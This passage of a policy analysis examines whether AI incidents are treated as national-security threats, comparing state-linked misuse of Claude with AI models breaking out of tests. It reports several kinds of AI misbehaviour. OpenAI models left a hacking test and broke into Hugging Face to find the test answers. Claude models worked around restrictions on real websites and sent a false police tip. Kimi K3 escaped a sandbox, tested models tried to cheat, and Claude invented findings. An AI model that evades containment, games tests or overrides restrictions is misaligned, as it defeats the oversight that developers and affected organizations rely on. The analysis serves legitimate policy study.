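| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking, in order to gain power | 49.4 | 73.2 |

When the scenario changed from misuse to misalignment, participants shifted most of the blame from the user to the AI. Making the AI power-hungry as well had no further effect. A further study included the AI's developer in the scenario. Participants saw the developer as a strong cause of the harm, and therefore held the user, but not the AI, less responsible.

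After reports that AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers during testing, YouGov asked in a British poll who bears the most responsibility for such incidents. The company that built the system came first with 56%, ahead of individual researchers (14%) and the government (8%). Most respondents also wanted companies to be legally liable (64%) and testing to be regulated more strictly (61%). Both are ways of dealing with a dangerous product, and ordinary institutions could carry them out.

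Focus groups also heard about the break-in at Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how a messaging firm tested arguments for AI regulation in July and August. The July script relied on warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well and conservatives hardly at all. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the break-in, which most participants had not heard of, and disaster began to seem plausible to them.

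Here a concrete event had more effect than famous speakers, which is weak evidence against the teller explanation. But participants still had to hear about the event from someone, and the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time. Conservatives also worried more than liberals about other countries, especially China, gaining control of AI chips. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unrestricted, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

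No published experiment seems to have varied the features of an AI incident and asked people whether they consider it a national-security matter or think a rival was behind it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a conjoint design, but it varies the purpose of a proposed regulation, who writes it and whether it applies nationally or internationally.

The missing experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could vary the model's country of origin, its capabilities, whom it harmed, and whether a person or the model itself was at fault. They would need to ask separately whether security agencies should take over and whether a foreign state is to blame, because one answer might depend on how dangerous the incident was and the other on who the perpetrator was.

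## AI companies' reports of misuse by foreign states

In those experiments, the researchers told participants who had carried out an attack, or how certain the government was about who did it. When someone misuses a real AI model, the company that runs the model is often the first to name a culprit. The company's finding doesn't commit any government to anything, and outsiders can check little of the evidence. But if the perpetrator explanation is right, a public accusation against a hostile state should be enough to alarm officials.

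### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded that a group it labelled GTG-1002 was using the tool to spy on about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. A handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Over ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts it found, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

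The campaign made news because the model did so much of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Jacob Klein, head of the company's threat intelligence team, said the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. But according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he also said people did the hardest part, which was building the software that gave Claude its tasks. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

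### How Anthropic arrived at China

The November report offers no evidence for the attribution. Anthropic gave some of its reasons in Klein's interview and more in Logan Graham's testimony at a December hearing, recorded in House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham leads the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities.

| Clue | What Anthropic reported | What it can show |
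|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and behaviour | The operators hid behind a sophisticated private network, and their infrastructure and habits overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups. | A link to known groups, if the earlier attributions were right |
| Targets | The choice of organizations fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. | Whose interests the campaign served, but not who ordered it |
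| Working hours | The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks and rested at weekends. | A time zone, and probably an office job |
| Holidays | Activity stopped during a Chinese holiday. | The country where the operators worked |

The last two clues are the weakest evidence of state involvement. An employee of a private firm in Shanghai works the same hours as a government spy, and a careful impostor could copy them. The overlap with known groups is the most important evidence of state sponsorship, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check because Anthropic published no details. Klein said that he could not reveal all the evidence.

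An AI company's attribution of misuse to a foreign state can rely on other people's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a campaign against more than twenty organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic called its attribution consistent with public reporting that linked the operators to a group known as Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies had already tied that group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, as Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*.

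Graham told Congress that Anthropic had "high confidence" in its finding about GTG-1002. Intelligence analysts use the phrase when they consider their evidence strong, but it does not mean they are certain. The full November report gives no level of confidence.

A developer has one great advantage over a government. Investigators of a break-in usually start from traces on the victim's computers, whereas a developer can study the attacker's instructions to the model, the time of each request and all the targets that the same accounts pursued, including those where the attack failed. But Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and none of the clues it has made public shows who gave the operators their orders. A government might know that from informants or intercepted messages.

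AI is also making sophistication a less useful clue to who is behind an operation. In 2025 Anthropic stressed that GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally coordinated, which suggested a state. By September 2026 it had concluded that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign, because lone hackers with AI could now run campaigns that used to need a skilled team.

### Doubts about the evidence

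Security specialists complained most about the lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations check whether the same attackers have reached them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, contrasted the report with a recent warning about Chinese espionage from American and allied cyber agencies, which included detailed indicators. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements. Everyone else still cannot check their own systems or the attribution.

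One reader asked Claude itself whether the report contained any evidence of Chinese state sponsorship. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quotes Claude's answer that there was none. That answer isn't proof, but anyone can confirm it by reading the report.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build a private one, and guessed that they wanted Washington to notice. The effort they put into hiding makes that less likely. Graham's explanation was that they used Claude because American models were the best available. The Russian case supports him, since it suggests that another state's spies made the same choice.

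A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, said that he was not familiar with Anthropic's report but criticized "accusations made without evidence" and added that China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). A denial was predictable whatever Anthropic had published, but the gap in its evidence made this one harder to rebut.

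### What Washington did

In a letter of November 26, leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. They wrote that the incident mattered for homeland security because it showed what a state-sponsored group could now do with commercial American AI. The committee relied on Anthropic's own report for its account of the foreign attack. Eleven of the letter's twelve footnotes cite that report, and the other cites a newspaper article about the campaign.

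Graham attended the hearing in Amodei's place. Representative Seth Magaziner went further there than Anthropic had, saying that the Chinese government had just launched the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Anthropic had blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, and Graham's written testimony described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may well have been American, but Anthropic has not identified them.

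Members also used the occasion to pursue causes they already had. Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, both Democrats, attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Thanedar also defended skilled immigration and asked about renewing a law, due to expire in January, that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. This is how Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs behave, and it supports the teller explanation because members used the same campaign to argue for several policies that predated it.

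IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that Andy Ogles, chair of the cybersecurity subcommittee, told the hearing that "this is about national security". According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, he then suggested that his subcommittee might take the modest step of forming a working group with industry.

The case met the four markers only in part. Lawmakers named a rival state and used the language of threat, but the visible response was a hearing, which needed no exceptional power. Intelligence agencies may have done more in secret with the information Anthropic gave them. On the public evidence, though, the involvement of a hostile state brought blame without security treatment. This counts against the simple form of the perpetrator explanation, which predicts both even when the damage is slight.

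The danger explanation fits this case better. Most of the break-ins failed, nobody died, and the harm from the successful ones is unknown. Officials could also treat the break-ins as an old problem with a new tool. Josh Brecheen, who chairs the oversight subcommittee, described Chinese theft of intellectual property as decades old. Doubt about who was responsible weakened support for retaliation in the survey experiments, but it is a less convincing explanation here because the lawmakers treated the attribution as settled.

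### How other developers report misuse

Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024, before Anthropic's warning, that hackers linked to foreign states were using AI.

At the December hearing, Royal Hansen, a Google vice president responsible for security engineering, said that government-backed hackers had until recently used AI mostly for routine tasks such as research, troubleshooting and writing. He said that over the past year Google had also found attackers using malicious software that called AI models while it ran. He described them as "deploying" this software in his spoken statement but "experimenting" with it in his written one. He did not name the governments in his opening statement.

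Committee members heard two warnings at the hearing and concentrated on Anthropic's, the only one that named a state. This is weak evidence that naming an enemy attracts attention, because the committee had called the hearing partly in response to Anthropic's case, and a mostly automated campaign was bigger news whether or not a state was named.

The companies also differ in how much they let others check their claims. Martin found that Anthropic's September 2026 report analysed several campaigns in more depth than similar reporting from OpenAI and, unlike OpenAI's, included indicators of compromise. This partly answered the complaints of the previous November. But Anthropic gave no overall figures for misuse, and it chose the cases because they were notable and novel. Such a selection probably overrepresents foreign spies, so readers can't infer from it what share of misuse states account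 for.

### Two undergraduates in Hunan

The September report also describes a group, GTG-10007, about whose members Anthropic knew a good deal, though it knew much less about whom they worked for. They were Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computing and communications at a university in the province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking.

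The group targeted about fifty organizations, including government agencies in several countries. It took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also used AI to look for unknown flaws in security products, and one of its workflows turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

Some of this looks like work for a state. Thirteen AI agents gathered public material on a schedule, including military doctrine and documents from American military and government websites, and Anthropic described this collection as "aligned with state intelligence priorities". But Anthropic also reported that the operators' hands-on intrusions were all against victims inside China, which would be a strange focus for a foreign intelligence service. The students could have been working for a contractor,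 building a portfolio to impress employers, or collecting material they hoped to sell. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not claim that the Chinese state had directed it.

Some news headlines blurred the distinction between activity from a country and activity by its government. Deccan Chronicle ran an AFP story as *China, Iran Among Countries That Have Used AI To Aid Spying* (2026), although the story's summary said only that the incidents had originated in China, Iran and west Africa. The headline may be right about some cases, since Anthropic's report also covers suspected state groups. But a reader would conclude that governments had done the spying, when for the Hunan group Anthropic had established only where the operators probably lived and what language they spoke. CNA ran a Reuters story as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*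 (2026), which grouped a suspected Russian spying operation with Chinese companies' attempts to copy Claude as national campaigns.

Specialist outlets attributed the operation to students rather than a government. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributed the search for software flaws to "Chinese undergraduates", and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* traced the operation to two students. Anthropic had identified two of the operators as students but left open who the others were. The evidence doesn't support attributing the operation to a government or to two students alone.

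American officials seem to have said nothing in public about the Hunan group, although in the same week three federal agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematically copying American models. Perhaps a few students with no proven sponsor gave officials too little basis for accusing Beijing. If so, Chinese nationality alone is not always enough for an incident to be seen as a threat from a rival state, at least by officials, who have more reason than headline writers to be careful.

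### Who gains when a company names a state

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives as well as its evidence. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the November report "90% Flex 10% Value", meaning it mostly showed off the product. Yann LeCun, the Meta researcher in IBTimes UK's headline, made the more serious charge of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

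Another charge is that a foreign enemy draws attention away from the developer's own failings. The committee's letter gives this some support. The operators had got past Anthropic's safeguards by deceiving Claude about the purpose of the work, and the company took up to two weeks to detect them. Yet CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign* reports that the letter stressed what such attackers could do "even when providers maintain strong safeguards" and commended Anthropic for coming forward. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the following July, with no foreign state involved, officials' letters criticized the company's controls. The charge would predict this contrast, though the cases differ in other ways, since OpenAI's own test caused the second break-in and outsiders caused the first.

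Anthropic also stood to gain from the policies it recommended. Graham urged Congress to keep advanced chips from China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors along with Chinese hackers. His argument should still be judged on its merits. He said that an American company could catch the operators and alert the government because they had to use an American model, and that this would be impossible if they had an equally good model of their own.

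Anthropic faced some scrutiny even though it blamed China. Magaziner asked Graham why detection had taken two weeks, said that a request to look for security weaknesses should have raised an immediate flag, and asked what regulation was needed to guarantee adequate safeguards. Anthropic had also volunteered the embarrassing fact that its product was the attackers' main tool. In the case of the Hunan group, it did not accuse the Chinese state, though many readers would have believed the accusation. A harder test of the motives of Anthropic and its American competitors would be whether they would publicly name an allied government that misused their models.

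The best defence of these reports is that victims and governments need the warning. Murray, despite his doubts, thought Anthropic's November 2025 report was a timely reminder to invest in security, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* accepted the attribution and treated the disclosure as a warning. But this defence supports publishing indicators more than naming a country, because organizations need the indicators far more to find out whether they have already been attacked. In November, Anthropic published the country's name without the indicators.

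Naming the state is more useful to those who have to judge what the attackers will do next and how to respond. The Russian operators stole designs and emails from companies that make drone technology. A manufacturer that knows a state wants its designs can expect the attackers to return even after a failed attempt, whereas a criminal looking for quick money might move on to an easier victim. Governments also need to know which state to confront. Both uses depend on the attribution being right, so a developer that names a state should publish its level of confidence and as many of its reasons as it safely can. Anthropic could have included the reasons that Klein and Graham later gave in its original report.

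## Models that act against their developers' intent

Officials could blame a hostile state when Anthropic reported misuse by Chinese hackers, but they can't when a company's own model breaks out of a test. If people see an incident as a national-security threat only when a rival is behind it, we would expect them to see this kind of failure as a shared hazard. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best case for checking this, partly because the public knew about the attack for five days before learning who was behind it.

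### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems, reached some internal data and stolen credentials. Hugging Face did not know which model the agent ran on. It might have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The company reported the attack to law enforcement.

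China would have been easy to suspect. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had blamed Chinese hackers for a mostly automated campaign. The disclosure also appeared on the day the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that shook stock markets, as The Stack noted. In the survey experiments, people with weak evidence relied on their existing opinion of the suspected country.

Early coverage of the Hugging Face breach accused nobody. The Stack wrote of an "unknown attacker". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) mentioned state hackers and criminals only as groups building similar tools. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini (2026) that his company had probably caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". He assumed that people had started the attack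 but didn't guess who.

China came into the story because the victim, Hugging Face, used a Chinese model to analyse the attack. It had first asked American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like hacking. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Forlini quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, as concluding that such safeguards only made America less competitive.

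People did not publicly blame a rival, even without a known culprit. This is weak evidence against the perpetrator explanation, because few officials commented in those five days, and Delangue, whose business depends on open models, had little reason to accuse the country that makes many of the best ones. The experiments also either named a suspect or asked participants to guess, and neither happened in this case.

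### What OpenAI's admission changed

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced some of the models' safeguards for a test of their hacking abilities, and the models had been looking for the answers to the test. *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

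The incident fit the earlier definitions of both misalignment and loss of control, and people described it in those terms almost immediately. In Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Logan Graham of Anthropic says he told his team to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident".

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, took the same view. Its *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) calls the incident a clear example of misalignment and recommends more research on the problem, mandatory incident reporting and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models. In June, CNAS had published a report calling Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to American national security. Although its experts were used to thinking about AI as a contest with China, they read this incident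 as a technical failure.

Some experts thought that even "misalignment", or at least the popular version of it, understated OpenAI's responsibility. Common Dreams quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". Khlaaf pointed out that OpenAI had directed the models to do the task and given them the access it required. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, agreed that the model had no malice and was "just trying to finish its homework", but thought this made it more frightening, because a model with bad instructions could do much worse.

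Khlaaf's objection helps distinguish two readings of an accident that people tend to confuse when there is no enemy. An accident can show that a technology is dangerous to everyone, which is the shared-hazard reading, or that one company was careless. Most of the official response was closer to the second reading.

### Two bills

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, House members introduced two bills that would let the federal government stop a dangerous model. Each bill would give that power to a different department.

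Lieu and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which created the Department of Homeland Security after the September 11 attacks. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and ignoring an order could cost it $20 million a day.

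The other bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require independent audits of the largest developers. The stated purpose of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is oversight of AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The department could also issue emergency orders to suspend a model (Whitford, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, 2026). The House sent the bill to its committees on commerce and science.

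The Kill Switch Act comes closer to security treatment by the four markers, since it involves a security department, the head of the intelligence agencies and an exceptional power, but its text names no foreign state. Some of its supporters also used security language without naming an enemy. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI said that the government must be able to shut AI systems down "when they threaten national security". Lieu preferred product-safety language, comparing the power to recalls of contaminated food and defective cars.

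But the incident did not produce these proposals. The draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. The audit bill grew out of an earlier draft by the same two members, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Before OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had already proposed testing by the National Security Agency. He then told Reuters that the incident was "precisely why" the country needed it. Each of these lawmakers had a solution ready and found a problem that suited it, as Kingdon's account of focusing events predicts.

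It is unclear whether the Kill Switch Act would have applied to the break-in its sponsors used to promote it. The bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the models left it, but OpenAI could argue that it was still under way.

### Letters and the White House

Most of the other responses were directed at OpenAI. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* quotes the fifteen Republican attorneys general, who wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" an experimental AI without "reasonable controls or oversight". That is close to the language of negligence, where the central question is whether someone took reasonable care. They also demanded that OpenAI preserve its data, as a lawyer would before a possible lawsuit.

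The leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked how the models had got past OpenAI's safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). The chair, Andy Ogles, had spoken of national security at the December hearing on the Chinese campaign. In the letter to OpenAI, Ogles (2026) wrote that "safety, security, and innovation must coexist" and raised the complaint that safeguards can hinder defenders.

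A week later Representative Greg Casar and 28 other members asked for the models' logs, in *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). OpenAI answered on August 31 without releasing them. In a follow-up letter, Casar called the answer insufficient and said it revealed "significant security errors" by OpenAI and the makers of software it relied on.

The White House did less. Reuters reported that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. According to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross ruled out a regulatory regime in early August, saying it would be obsolete within 48 hours, and talked instead about sharing information with industry. The administration was already setting up voluntary reviews of new models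 under Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed in June.

| Who responded | What they did or proposed | How they treated the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen Republican attorneys general | Told OpenAI to preserve its data | Corporate negligence |
| Casar and 28 other House members | Demanded the models' logs | Corporate negligence, with a call for regulation |
| House cybersecurity subcommittee | Asked for a briefing | A company's security failure |
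| Obernolte and Trahan | Independent audits under the Commerce Department | A reason to regulate the industry |
| Lieu and Moran | Shutdown orders from Homeland Security | A security matter, argued partly as product safety |
| Warner | Testing by the National Security Agency | A security matter |
| White House | Monitoring and voluntary cooperation | A problem to manage with industry |

Most of this fits the perpetrator explanation, because officials generally treated the escape as OpenAI's failure and left it to ordinary institutions. The danger explanation fits less well. These models were among the most capable hackers in existence, yet security agencies had no visible control of the case, although two proposals would give them new powers. However, the harm was small, and OpenAI had deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it by the end of July, which left little for an agency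 to take over.

### China as a reason to hold back

None of these officials seems to have blamed China for the break-in. Several people mentioned China anyway, usually as a reason not to restrict American companies.

Trump most clearly applied the rival-threat framing to the response rather than to the incident itself. When Mitchell asked on July 29 whether he was considering controls on AI, he said "we're looking at controls", then added that China had virtually none and that he did not want America to come second. In his account, the danger came from an American model, but responding to it would give China an advantage.

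Soni and Singh of Reuters made a similar connection a day after the admission, writing that the case was adding to fears that American safeguards would drive customers to Chinese models. One analyst they quoted wanted AI companies to give trusted defenders more access instead of removing the safeguards. That is a sensible answer to the problem Hugging Face had after the break-in, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's models from leaving their test environment.

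Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticises the whole debate for being about who was winning the AI race. Its example is the ban on Chinese models that the administration was reportedly considering. A ban would not have stopped the model that escaped, which was American and ran on American chips in an American data centre. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, adds that a ban could have done harm by depriving Hugging Face of the one model that helped it.

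Both are right about the ban. Chatham House's broader complaint is a less convincing account of the response to the incident, partly because it appeared on July 24, before most of the letters. The letters were mainly about what OpenAI's models had done and why OpenAI had failed to stop them. The race with China had more influence on the arguments against acting than on the accusations.

Few people concluded that rivals should work together on the hazard they shared. Casar did call for international cooperation, and the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) mentioned talks on AI risk that the United States and China were reportedly planning for September. But the main bills and letters dealt with American companies.

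### Anthropic, Meta and a false tip to the police

Officials reacted to similar failures at other companies much as they had to OpenAI's in July, though more mildly, which suggests that the July response didn't depend on something peculiar to OpenAI. Anthropic soon disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, and Meta disclosed one on August 6. Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* reports that twenty-two House members wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that House Democrats wanted the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify under oath. Lieu said on television that the new cases made his bill more urgent, according to *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

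Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, from October 2026, describes further cases, in which Claude took actions on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

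In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The Philadelphia police responded to the false lead by complaining about the company's slowness, as they might about a faulty alarm system. If a foreign intelligence service had given the same lead to American murder detectives, somebody would surely have called it interference. The lack of intent and the lack of damage probably both explain much of this difference, but the case cannot separate their effects. It suggests that having a government victim is not enough to make an incident a national-security matter.

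### The escape of Kimi K3

All these models were American. On August 6 an American security firm, Frontier Security, seemed to have found the same failure in a Chinese model. It reported that Kimi K3 had left a test environment, gone online and found the answers to the test.

The first reports grouped the case with the American ones. A Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2026) presented it as the latest sign that AI companies might not control their technology, and said that Moonshot "joins" OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Frontier Security warned that other capable models would probably do the same, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. The warning was well founded, because the UK's AI Security Institute had reported in July that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

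The headlines were less even-handed. The Standard's referred to a "Chinese startup", and The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) began with the country's name. Insurance Journal's list of related stories names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta without calling any of them American. Editors may have thought that readers would not recognize Moonshot. Even so, people who read only the headlines would have associated the loss of control over models with three individual companies and with China, rather than with Moonshot.

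No American official seems to have publicly treated the escape as a threat from China. This seems to count only weakly against the perpetrator explanation, because the case is not very similar to OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI's models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The developer | An outside American firm |
| Harm to others | Break-in at Hugging Face and use of accounts on other services | None reported |
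| What the model had to overcome | An environment designed to isolate it | Very little, because the tester had set up the environment wrongly |
| Who confirmed the event | The developer and the victim | Only the tester |
| Who can use the model | The public can use GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards, but not the prototype | Anyone who downloads it |

The AI Security Institute also disputed the evidence. Frontier Security had used the institute's free software, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had offered no evidence for its claims and that the problems came from how it had configured the tool. An official who wanted to blame China could have cited only an escape that harmed no one, in a test that an American firm had allegedly set up badly. Few people would have been alarmed by that, wherever the model came from.

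Officials in Washington had also started to worry about Chinese models before any of them escaped. In April, two House committees opened an investigation into the security risks of using them (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). On July 20, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the administration was considering ways to keep American companies from using open Chinese models. Officials who already regarded Kimi K3 as a security problem might have seen no need to say so again in August, so their silence about the escape doesn't show that they were unconcerned about the model.

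Kimi K3's abilities alone can't explain their earlier worry either. In July the British institute and CAISI tested the model together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it clearly weaker at hacking than the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. However, its safeguards did not stop it from trying, whereas the public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking.

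Moonshot cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and anyone can alter their copy. The same would be true of an equally capable open-weight model from an American company, so the danger explanation can account for some of the worry without reference to nationality. A fair comparison would need either a Chinese closed model that broke into an American firm during its developer's own tests, or an American open-weight model that escaped as Kimi K3 did.

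The responses to the July break-in would be little help with an open-weight model. Lieu said that the Kill Switch Act, as written, would not affect such models, because the government can't work with a developer to fix something that people have already copied. The White House's voluntary reviews also exclude them, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. If a Chinese open-weight model did serious damage, the most readily available measures would be those already under discussion, which restrict models by country of origin. Officials might then turn to a policy aimed at China even if they believed the failure could have happened to any developer.

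## Whether it matters that the technology is foreign

A policy that restricts models by country treats a technology's country and company of origin as dangers in themselves. To justify the policy, its supporters only have to show that a foreign state could use the product to cause an incident, even if none has happened.

People who see foreign technology as a security risk argue mainly that a government can compel its own companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to help with intelligence work, so a firm that has never spied on its customers might be made to start. Updates add to the risk, because a product that passes inspection may later run different code. Dependence also gives the supplier's government leverage, since a country whose hospitals run on foreign software has to be careful about angering that government.

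All of this applies to American products too, if the buyer is not American. American law can require American companies to hand over foreigners' data, and the European Union's highest court has twice struck down data-transfer agreements partly for that reason. A European who wants to exclude only Chinese software must therefore also assume that Washington is less likely than Beijing to abuse its power. Wendt made the same point about British and North Korean nuclear weapons, and it makes a product's country of origin a good test of the perpetrator explanation.

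### Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok

The United States has four main tools for acting on provenance:

- Procurement bans stop government agencies, and often their contractors, from buying or using a product.
- The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules, based on a 2019 executive order, let it block private purchases of technology from companies subject to "foreign adversaries" such as China and Russia.
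- The Entity List names foreign organizations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. It restricts what a company can buy, not what it can sell.
- Forced divestiture makes a foreign owner sell a business or lose access to the American market.

Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company, made software that could read almost every file on a computer. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove it, citing the risk from the company's alleged ties to Russian intelligence and from Russian laws that could compel its help. A month later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a 2015 incident in which Russian hackers stole secret files from a National Security Agency contractor's home computer, apparently after locating them through Kaspersky's software. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy. In 2024 the Commerce Department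 banned the company from selling its software to any American customer.

American officials acted against Huawei, a maker of telecommunications equipment, without publicly proving that it had spied for China. Congress barred federal agencies from buying its equipment in 2018. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2019, but the formal reason was an indictment for evading sanctions on Iran, which was unrelated to the safety of its equipment. British inspectors did find serious flaws in Huawei's code, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed them to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state was behind them. Britain still decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, after new American sanctions made the company's supply of chips uncertain.

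TikTok had a small incident in 2022, when its Chinese owner, ByteDance, admitted that employees had looked up journalists' data to find out who was leaking to them. A 2024 law required ByteDance to sell the American app or see it banned, although government lawyers acknowledged they had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the data the app collected. A year later ByteDance transferred the American business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%.

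In all three cases, officials could act on the possibility that a foreign government would use the product against Americans, without proving in public that one had. The incidents probably made it easier to act, but officials had already suspected these companies for years, so the incidents confirmed an existing view that they posed a threat from a rival country.

### DeepSeek's app and its models

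The same thing happened faster with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025. Within about three weeks of the release, Taiwan, Australia, several South Korean ministries and the state of Texas had restricted the app on government devices. In that period, the security company Wiz found that a DeepSeek database containing chat histories was open to anyone on the internet. But the Texas governor's stated reason was the danger of the Chinese Communist Party collecting data, a danger that would have existed even without the leak.

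Eight months later CAISI, the government's AI testing body within NIST, published its own evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compares three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

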